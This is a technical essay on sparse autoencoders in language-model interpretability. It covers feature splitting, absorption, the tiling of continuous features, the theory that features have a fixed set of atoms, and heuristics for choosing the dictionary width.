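In one French example, the parent is a latent that responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it is active much more widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" is active. In the web text, the "as" latent was almost always active without the foreign-word latent. The parent-child relationship exists only in the new data, so training could not have removed it.

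The violations show that a dictionary can fail the test, but the clean result on web text is weaker evidence than one might expect from 14 million pairs. A single token where the child is active and the parent is off can be enough for a pair to pass. The pairwise test therefore mainly detects strict hierarchies, and it might miss a "labrador" latent that occasionally responded to a golden retriever statue. Dorrell also only partially searched larger sets of latents. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

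### Where splitting stops

If latents were unlimited, splitting could keep lowering the loss until no input required two latents at once. As in the "Canada" example, a single latent pointing in an input's direction can replace two at a lower penalty.

Inputs can still share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a straight line outwards from the offset $b$. In the limit, the dictionary needs one latent per ray of data. It needs no latent for inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$, because activating one would increase the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. When $\lambda$ is very small, the best $b$ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

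He also derives a test for whether splitting has finished. Another latent can't lower the loss if

$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert \le \lambda$$

which means that the residual is no longer than $\lambda$ for any input. To see why, consider a new latent that points along a residual of length $r$. A small activation $a$ reduces the squared error by about $2ra$ and adds $2\lambda a$ to the penalty, so it helps only if $r$ is greater than $\lambda$. A dictionary that passes this test and can't be improved by small changes is a global optimum.

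For the coloured shapes, with the offset held at zero, the penalty shrinks each active latent by $\lambda$. The six-latent dictionary leaves a residual of $\lambda$ in both the colour and shape directions, with a total length of about $1.41\lambda$. This is above the threshold, so further splitting lowers the loss. The nine-latent dictionary leaves a residual of length exactly $\lambda$, so splitting stops.

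The GPT-2 dictionary doesn't seem to have reached its stopping point. Dorrell estimates a typical $\lambda$ of about 2.3 for it, while the residuals on web text have a standard deviation of about 3 along their largest directions. Some residuals are therefore almost certainly too long, and more latents would lower the loss.

Training a bigger SAE is therefore not a reliable way to find the true features. A bigger SAE may well add features that a smaller one lacks, as the stitching experiments showed. But the loss can keep falling as the SAE splits features it already has, so we can't tell from the loss when no missing features remain. The L1 penalty also leaves out the extra information needed to choose features from a longer list, which the entropy test for splitting includes.

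The end point also depends on $\lambda$, which the user chooses. For the same network, a larger $\lambda$ allows longer residuals and can stop splitting earlier. With a small $\lambda$ and activation vectors that rarely point in exactly the same direction, the limit is close to one latent per training token. Nothing in Dorrell's limit singles out a fixed set of atoms, though defenders of such a set reply that the atoms return at larger widths.

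His results describe an ideal case, however. A real encoder computes each activation with one linear step and a threshold, so it may be unable to produce the activations that the optimal dictionary needs. This limitation matters for features that vary continuously.

### Features without natural parts

Some properties, such as a person's age or the temperature, vary continuously instead of being either present or absent, and networks often represent them along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using texts that varied mainly in one property. The days of the week formed a ring, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests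 that the model uses these shapes. They call the shapes manifolds, but note that real representations may not fit the strict mathematical definition.

A ring has no natural number of parts, but the L1 penalty always favours dividing it more finely. For points on a circle of radius 1 and latents with evenly spaced directions, reconstructing a point exactly from its two nearest directions takes an average total activation of 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, but by less and less.

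In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on this kind of circle. As they added latents, each latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Dividing a continuous feature this way is called tiling.

Tiling is another possible explanation for the weekday latents that Bussmann and Leask found in GPT-2 Small. If GPT-2 represents weekdays as a ring, that ring is a single two-dimensional feature, and the latent for each day covers a different part of it. The latents would then be neither real features themselves nor composites of simpler ones.

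### Can tiling crowd out rarer features?

Tiling would be a more serious problem if it used up latents that could have represented something new. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a question of how to spend a budget. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and the SAE gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ latents. $L(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when the feature occurs. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy directions at right angles, the total loss is

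$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one latent. The best use of $N$ latents is then to cover the $N$ most common features, and ten times as many latents will cover ten times as many features.

For continuous features, the model assumes two power laws. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on any one feature falls with the number of latents assigned to it as $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, adding latents to a feature continues to bring small improvements even after it has many.

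At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss. The benefit of the last latent, which is proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, must therefore be the same for every feature. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and the most common features keep a fixed fraction of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. Feature $i$ gets roughly $N i^{-\gamma}$ latents, up to a constant, and the SAE finds it only if that number is at least about 1. The number of features found therefore grows as

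$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 5/6, so ten times as many latents would find about 6.8 times as many features, and a thousand times as many would find about 316 times as many. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, so tiling causes no lasting loss of efficiency.

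A single continuous feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common feature was continuous and all the others were either present or absent. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents tiled the continuous one.

#### Do real SAEs behave like this?

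Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because they can't measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$ directly. In a few Gemma Scope SAEs, they ranked latents by how often they were active and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and $\beta$ could not be smaller than that. In any case, latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies, because splitting, absorption and tiling distort them.

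The results for $\beta$ depend on the shape of the feature. For points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and in the higher-dimensional cases the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if the feature varied in intensity, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, because the SAE used one latent for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the bad regime.

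The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. Dorrell's ideal dictionary would still tile the feature, since changing the intensity only moves a point along its ray. But a standard encoder switches each latent on when the vector's component along some direction exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a latent responds to points within about 18 degrees of its direction at distance 1 from the centre, and within about 62 degrees at distance 2. Tiles that are narrow at one intensity therefore overlap heavily at a higher one.

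Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found no large group of such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.97), but in the SAE they examined more closely, the near-duplicates were dead.

Bhalla and colleagues found clearer signs of tiling in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as large as the activation vector, and found that reconstructing each manifold took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years. On the weekday ring, different latents dominated in different regions.

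These results show that real SAEs spread continuous features over more latents than necessary, but they don't show that this tiling keeps SAEs from learning rarer features. Showing this would require evidence that, as a dictionary grows, most of the added latents go to manifolds it already covers.

### Making groups of latents the unit

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active across the whole manifold, and their activations together give the position on it. In shattering, different latents cover different regions. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group is enough on its own. In Llama, they mostly saw dilution.

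The number of active latents can determine which of these occurs. Bhalla and colleagues created artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on it. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with more.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain mathematically why too few active latents cause splitting. Suppose that a feature fills a region of a $d$-dimensional space at distance $t$ from the origin, and that at most $k$ latents can represent it at once. If $k$ is less than $d$, keeping the error below a small $\varepsilon$ requires at least

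$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32. With two active latents it multiplies it by 4. Once six can be active together, six latents reconstruct the feature perfectly.

An L1 penalty encourages splitting even then. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too strong, adding almost any new direction within the feature's own space lowers the loss. As with the coloured shapes, the reason is shrinkage, which leaves a residual of length $\sqrt{d}\,\lambda$ when $d$ latents at right angles are all active, but only $\lambda$ when one is. They don't claim this for TopK, where the pressure to split comes from the limit on active latents.

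That pressure can be strong. In artificial data with a 16-dimensional feature, lowering the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that made up 90% of the feature's reconstruction from about 32 to about 647. For a four-dimensional feature, that number stayed near 8. The reconstruction also got worse, so part of the increase may reflect poor fits. Still, a setting that most users think of as controlling sparsity changed the granularity of the 16-dimensional feature about twentyfold.

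Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), replaces single directions with groups of directions. It limits how many groups can be active but doesn't penalize individual activations within a group, so splitting a feature no longer makes the description sparser. A separate penalty reduces the number of dimensions each group uses. On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared a SASA of 4,096 six-direction groups to ordinary SAEs with the same total number of directions.

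| | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter cases fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% (best of three) |
| Correct member identified (e.g. which weekday) | 86.2% | 68.9% (best of three) |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Score for written explanations of units | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The second row reports whether a unit chosen because it detects, say, weekdays also shows which weekday it is. Each ordinary SAE could use up to six latents for this, so SASA's advantage doesn't come from having more directions. The lower explanation score makes sense if a group covers several related things, because a short description is then less likely to fit them all.

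A possibly easier approach is to train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed, but grouping them by which ones tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, worked better. The test was small, with three latents for each property. Using the method on a larger scale, they also found a manifold they hadn't known about, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard grouping afterwards as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

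Grouping still requires someone to choose a granularity by setting the number and size of the groups. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the group size from six to two, average absorption in families such as weekdays and countries rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary SAE's 46.4%. Larger groups can also combine things that people would normally separate. One group in the GPT-2 SASA responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six-dimensional space, and the training objective doesn't determine whether that is one feature or four.

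## The theory that features have a fixed set of atoms

Dorrell's limit has one latent for each ray of data, not a fixed set of atoms. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead assume that a network builds all its representations from one fixed list of features. They work out what SAEs of different sizes should then learn and compare these predictions with real SAEs.

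### The assumption

The starting point is a stricter version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$. Each of the $M$ columns of $A$ has length 1 and gives the direction of one atom, and $z(x)$ lists the strength of each atom in $f(x)$. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any input. The equation is exact, so the atoms account for all of $f(x)$.

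The directions must also stay clearly distinct from each other. For every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, Peng and colleagues require

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This means that two different sets of strengths can never produce the same vector. If $z$ and $z'$ both produced it, $A(z - z')$ would be zero, and the condition forbids this because $z - z'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. There can still be many more atoms than dimensions.

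### Why a smaller exact dictionary needs twice as many active units

Earlier uniqueness results for dictionary learning, such as Hillar and Sommer's from 2015, showed that if the data is varied enough, only one dictionary with exactly $M$ directions and at most $K$ active per input can fit it. This doesn't settle the question of granularity, because a dictionary of a different size might fit just as well.

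Peng and colleagues let the size vary. They call the data rich if every set of $K$ atoms occurs together, in such varied proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all the mixtures. For two atoms, this means that the mixtures don't all lie on a finite number of lines. They then prove two limits on any other dictionary that also keeps its directions distinct and reconstructs every vector exactly:

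- Whatever its size, it must sometimes use at least $K$ units on one input.
- If it has fewer than $M$ units, it must sometimes use at least $2K$.

The proof begins with any $K$ atoms. The rival dictionary has only a finite number of sets of $k$ units, and the mixtures of these atoms are too varied for those sets to reconstruct them all unless one set can reconstruct every mixture by itself. So $k$ can't be less than $K$.

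Now suppose that $k$ is less than $2K$. Then any $K$ atoms together use fewer than $2K$ units. But any $2K$ atoms point in independent directions, so they need at least $2K$ units. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts imply a one-to-one pairing of atoms with units, so the rival dictionary has at least $M$ units.

The coloured shapes seem to contradict this, because nine combined latents reconstructed them with one active latent instead of two. But the shapes are simpler than rich data, since every colour and shape had a strength of exactly 1 and no object had two colours. If "blue" could be strong in one square and faint in another, a single "blue square" direction could not reconstruct both.

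For nearly all choices of atomic directions, there is also a limit that rises with the share of atoms that an exact dictionary leaves out. If it has $M'$ units (more than the number of dimensions $d$), it must sometimes use at least

$$1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{M - M'}{M}$$

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, dropping a tenth of the atoms raises this to 309, however small $K$ is.

None of this shows that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption.

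### What a dictionary that is too small should learn

Nobody knows how many atoms a real model would have, and an SAE trained on it is probably too small to represent them all. The theory's central result, the recovery principle, is that an undersized SAE should learn the most common atoms rather than new units of its own.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. The tail mass is the total for all atoms after the first $m$:

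$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

Suppose that a dictionary has $m$ units, uses up to $K$ at once, and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It must then recover every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. "Recover" means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs.

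This is because a dictionary can keep the $m$ most common atoms and make errors only when a rarer one is present, so its error is at most proportional to $T(m)$. Any good dictionary must do about as well, and a dictionary missing a very common atom would make errors too often.

The data must meet three conditions: exactly $K$ atoms are present on every input, their strengths vary over the whole range, and each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom. The last condition fails for "dog" and "labrador", because "labrador" never occurs without "dog", so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. If the family is common enough compared with the tail, this version guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs for all three. Their directions may still be wrong, because a higher activation on the "dog" latent can make up for a "labrador"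 direction that has lost some of its "dog" component.

#### How weak the guarantee is

The guarantee covers few atoms. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large.

The constant $C$ is a worse problem. With $K = 32$, the lowest setting in the experiments described below, the steps of the proof give a $C$ above $10^{3000}$. The condition then holds only if the atoms left out of the dictionary practically never occur. A better proof might lower $C$ enormously, but this one gives no guarantee for a dictionary of realistic size.

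In simulations, Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight present at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents. These SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. In one setting, with $k$ at the true value of 8, between 94% and 96% of the latents at each width had a match in every larger SAE, judged by their activations. So training can produce the results the theory predicts when the data satisfies its assumptions.

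### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on real data: many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents for the atoms common in both sets of texts, and large enough SAEs should have latents for both parents and children.

They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, doubling the width each time from 512 to 131,072. The value of $k$ was 32 for widths up to 4,096, 128 for the two largest, and 64 for those in between.

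A latent counted as persistent if every larger SAE had a one-to-one match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows the share of persistent latents at three widths. For Gemini, it also shows the share of latents that had a match in a second SAE of the same width trained from a different random seed.

| Width | Matched under another seed (Gemini) | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) |
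|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the latents at a dictionary width of 4,096 persisted through five doublings of the width, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger dictionary replaces all latents with narrower ones. Persistent latents also tended to be more common, as the theory predicts, although this relationship was weaker at the smallest widths.

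The 512-latent row fits the theory less well. Nearly all of those latents reappeared under a different seed, but only 59% remained as the dictionary grew. At least 32% were therefore reproducible but didn't remain in larger dictionaries, so finding the same latent in a second training run is not enough to show that it is an atom.

To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across any two collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in the data. This gap is a little less impressive than it sounds, since eight of the ten pairs of collections share some texts. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because components that account for similar amounts of variation can change direction with small changes in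 the data.

The third test used words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological rank. For each group, the researchers picked the single best latent on half of the data and scored it on the other half with F1, which combines precision and recall. Average scores at every level, broad or narrow, were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

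Some of this improvement could come from having more latents to choose from. But the scores for broad groups should have fallen if splitting had simply continued. The largest Gemini SAE also contained chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 parent-child pairs in it.

### Splitting that reverses

If both parents and children are atoms, a parent that disappears through splitting should return when the dictionary gets large enough. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat", where every pet is a dog or a cat.

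If the dictionary has only one latent for "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and the latent is active for every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent is active for all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The mixed directions are called molecules.

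The example doesn't explain why the dictionary would take the last step and add a third latent. If every atom has a strength of 1, the two mixed latents already reconstruct every pet exactly, with only one latent active at a time. The third latent helps only when the proportions vary. Suppose that on some input "pet" has a strength of 1 and "cat" has a strength of 0.5. The "pet plus cat" latent can at best reconstruct 0.75 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents leave no error. The return of the parent therefore depends on the same variation in strengths that the uniqueness theorem requires.

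The Gemini SAEs did show a parent disappearing and coming back. For each width, the researchers found the latent that best identified words starting with "a" and measured its recall, the share of such words on which it was active:

| Width | $k$ | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
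| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the "a" latent on most words in those groups, and each contained some of the general "a" direction. This is absorption, as with "short". At 131,072 latents, the narrow latents remained, with recalls between 75% and 80% for the same three groups, but the "a" latent was active on their words again.

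### Too few active latents

Those rows differ in sparsity as well as dictionary size, since the largest SAE could use four times as many latents at once. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller SAEs with $k = 128$, the dip disappeared.

The "a" latent seems to have lost its words because the SAE had too few active latents, not because it had too few latents overall. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may result mainly from setting $k$ too low. The check covered only five of the nine widths and skipped 2,048, but it leaves little reason to expect that a wider dictionary alone will restore lost parent latents.

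Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain why too low a limit does this kind of damage. Suppose two features are at right angles, each with a strength of 1, and the data contains the first alone, the second alone, and both together equally often. The SAE may use only one latent at a time. If its latents point in the correct directions, it reconstructs the single features perfectly but makes a squared error of 1 whenever both occur. If the first latent tilts about 32 degrees towards the second feature, the error rises to 0.28 on the first feature alone but falls to 0.11 on the pair. The total drops from 1 to 0.38, so training favours the wrong direction.

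"Sparse but Wrong" proves that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum. In one experiment, an SAE was started at the correct solution for five features, with its L0 set to 1.8 when the true L0 was 2. One of the features tended to occur with the other four, and training mixed some of it into all four of their latents. When the correlation was reversed, the four latents picked up a negative amount of that feature. In a language model, this could put a negative "Harry Potter" component into a latent for French poetry.

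Chanin and colleagues found absorption near the true sparsity, but their limit was slightly below the true average. In the five-feature experiment, a shortfall of only 0.2 distorted the latents. So their experiment doesn't show that absorption would still occur if the limit were high enough.

Raising an L0 limit that was too low may not fix the latents learned under it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with L0 too low and gradually raised it to the correct value, many latents stayed wrong. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it worked.

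#### The right limit also depends on the width

Using a high $k$ in every SAE has a drawback, because fewer latents persist. For Gemini, raising $k$ to 128, the setting that kept the "a" latent intact, reduced the persistent share from 59% to 43% at 512 latents and from 73% to 59% at 4,096.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found something similar in artificial data with 50 features. The best L0 for an SAE with only 25 latents was about 7.6 instead of 11, because on average only that many of the 25 most common features were active at a time. The recovery principle, by contrast, assumes the same $K$ for dictionaries of every size.

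Even at 7.6, the 25 latents still contained pieces of the features that had no latent, so the dictionary held more than just the most common atoms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows small errors in direction and guarantees a latent only for atoms far more common than the missing ones.

There may be no single right L0, even at one width. In Gemma-2-2b, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed than an L0 of 200 did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

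### What a similarity of 0.7 can hide

The persistence figures depend on what counts as a match. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other preserves only about half of its squared length.

In the pet example, the "pet plus cat" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with pure "cat", so it counts as a match for the atom. The smallest dictionary's single latent has a similarity of 0.87 with both latents of the middle one and 0.82 with pure "pet". By this measure it persists at every size, even though the middle dictionary has no latent that is active for all pets. Latents can therefore persist at a high rate even when the dictionaries consist largely of molecules.

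Comparing activations detects a lost parent better than comparing directions does, because when there are many kinds of pet, a latent for all of them correlates only weakly with a latent for one. By this measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted from 4,096. Both figures are lower than those from comparing directions, but still substantial. Comparing activations can't distinguish atoms from molecules either, because a latent for "pet plus cat" is active on exactly the same inputs as one for "cat".

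### Latents that depend on the random seed

Peng and colleagues took the 0.7 threshold from a study that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The threshold separated close matches from latents paired with something unrelated, and the two groups were fairly distinct.

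The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents when each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30% with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well.

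The recovery principle can accommodate this, because it applies only to the most common atoms, and the rest of the dictionary can vary. Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents shared by all nine runs included the most frequently active ones, but that the shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew. This doesn't refute the theory, because the number of shared latents can still rise while the fraction falls, but it means that the theory leaves a growing part of each dictionary unexplained.

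Some seed-dependent latents may come from features that have no unique set of directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 artificial features. Eighty of them had independent directions, and nearly all of these reappeared in SAEs trained with different seeds. The other 20 all lay in a single plane, and their chance of reappearing was about 25%. The SAEs found roughly the same plane but divided it differently.

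The atomic theory assumes that any $2K$ atoms point in independent directions, but such a plane has room for only two. So if a model really does represent weekdays as a ring in two dimensions, the seven days can't all be atoms. Peng and colleagues reply that rings can also arise from atoms that tend to be active together. They selected 12 month-related latents from the largest Gemini SAE and found that a small set of such latents could reproduce the curved arrangement of dates. This shows that atoms are compatible with curves, though it doesn't establish that the model's curves are made of them.

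### Embeddings and stand-in atoms

Most evidence on splitting comes from activations inside language models, which have one vector per token. An embedding model's single vector for a whole text may be organised quite differently. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to, as a natural next place to test the theory.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) provides some related evidence from the residual stream. It compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents matched the reference SAE's under a strict test. With 50 million, 29% did. So in practice, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same latents,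 even though the recovery principle derives common atoms from good reconstruction alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its constant is so large, but it is a reason not to rely on the theorem here.

The account of molecules also needs a list of atoms, and Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest Gemini SAE as stand-ins. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responds both to the word "transform" and to questions about the Transformers films. They approximated its direction with a sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE, including separate ones for the word, the films and electrical transformers. The sum had a similarity of 0.975 with the original direction.

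This makes the small SAE's latent look like a mixture, but a still larger SAE might make the latents that replace it look like mixtures too. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE also did the reverse, approximating latents from a large dictionary as sums of broader units. Writing one set of directions in terms of another doesn't establish which set is more basic.

Finding the same features in separate models would be better evidence that they are real atoms. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs had about 11,000 latents whose activations matched at 0.7, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. That is a lot of agreement between models from different companies, but the matching latents make up only about 8% of each dictionary.

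### Does this contradict Dorrell's limit?

One theory says that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed list, and the other says that they can keep splitting until every ray of data has its own latent. Both can be true, because they concern different problems:

| | Peng and colleagues | Dorrell |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | At most $K$ active latents | L1 penalty on activations |
| Width | Fewer latents than atoms | Unlimited |
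| Data | Varied mixtures of atoms | A finite sample |
| Nearly parallel latents | Excluded | Allowed |
| Outcome | The most common atoms | One latent per ray |

Any finite collection of vectors lies on a finite number of lines, so it can never be as rich as the uniqueness theorem requires. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a dictionary with one latent per vector, which reconstructs each vector exactly with one active latent. In practice, the assumption of rich data is reasonable only while the dictionary is much smaller than the data. The largest SAE in the embedding tests had about 685 texts per latent, so it was far from Dorrell's limit.

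Peng and colleagues also exclude that limit in their definition of a dictionary. The learned directions must satisfy the same condition as the atoms, so no two latents can have a cosine similarity above $1 - \gamma^2$, which is 0.75 when $\gamma = 0.5$. Endless splitting produces latents much closer together than that. Under these rules, a dictionary with more latents than atoms would reconstruct everything with the atoms and leave the surplus latents unused. But ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce these rules, so surplus latents in a real SAE could keep splitting.

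Even at ordinary widths, the correct directions can be stable under a fixed limit on the number of active latents even though they aren't stable under an L1 penalty. Tilting the "labrador" direction towards "dog" lowers the L1 penalty, because the "dog" latent can then be less active. The atomic theory requires the strengths of features to vary, so on a few inputs "dog" will be so weak that its latent would need a negative activation after the tilt, which leaves a small error. For a small enough tilt, the reduction in the penalty on all the other labradors outweighs this error, so the tilt still lowers the total loss under L1. With a fixed limit of $K$ active latents and no penalty on their activations, the tilt only adds error.

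This affects the advice each theory gives. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit, had clusters of similar latents, such as those for places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues interpret these latents as molecules and conclude that the penalty was too high. But Dorrell's condition on parents and children doesn't depend on the penalty's strength. Even if a weaker penalty reduced the clustering, an optimal SAE still couldn't have both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when the "dog" latent is.

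We can't decide between them from the existing measurements. Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs among the latents he tested in GPT-2 Small, while Peng and colleagues found over 100,000 pairs in a Gemini SAE. But Peng and colleagues counted a pair if the parent was active in roughly 70% or more of the cases where the child was active, and Dorrell's condition excludes only pairs where the parent is active in 100% of those cases. A fairer test would be to train L1 and TopK SAEs on the same residual-stream activations, with the same width and L0, and count strict pairs in both. If the atomic theory is right about TopK SAEs, they should gain strict pairs as their width increases, while well-trained L1 SAEs should have almost none at any width.

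## Rules for choosing the number of clusters, applied to dictionaries

Neither the atomic theory nor Dorrell's limit gives a width for a real SAE, but anyone training one still has to pick a number. Statisticians have long faced a similar choice in cluster analysis, which sorts data points into groups. The most widely used method, k-means, needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres, assigns each point $x$ to the nearest one, and moves the centres $c_j$ to make this error as small as it can:

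$$\text{SSE}_k = \sum_x \min_{j} \lVert x - c_j \rVert^2$$

A larger $k$ can always reduce the clustering error, just as a larger dictionary can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. Adding a centre on any point that doesn't already have one lowers the clustering error. Choosing $k$ therefore requires another rule, and each rule assumes a different definition of a cluster.

### The elbow

The best-known rule is to plot the error against $k$ and look for a bend, or elbow, where the curve flattens. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe it as statistical folklore. The idea is that each new centre separates two real groups until $k$ reaches the true number of groups. After that, each new centre splits a single group, which reduces the error much less. The rule assumes that clusters are compact, well separated and similar in importance.

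Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows that the elbow curve looks much the same whether or not the data contains separate clusters. Three well-separated groups give a bend at three, but evenly spread data and a single bell-shaped cloud give similar curves. On data with 25 clusters, formulas for locating the elbow gave answers from 3 to 38, and none gave 25.

A calculation explains the resemblance. If $k$ centres divide an evenly filled interval into equal parts, each part is $k$ times narrower than the whole, so the average squared distance to the nearest centre is $k^2$ times smaller. In $d$ dimensions this average falls roughly as $k^{-2/d}$. That curve drops steeply and then flattens, even though the data has no clusters.

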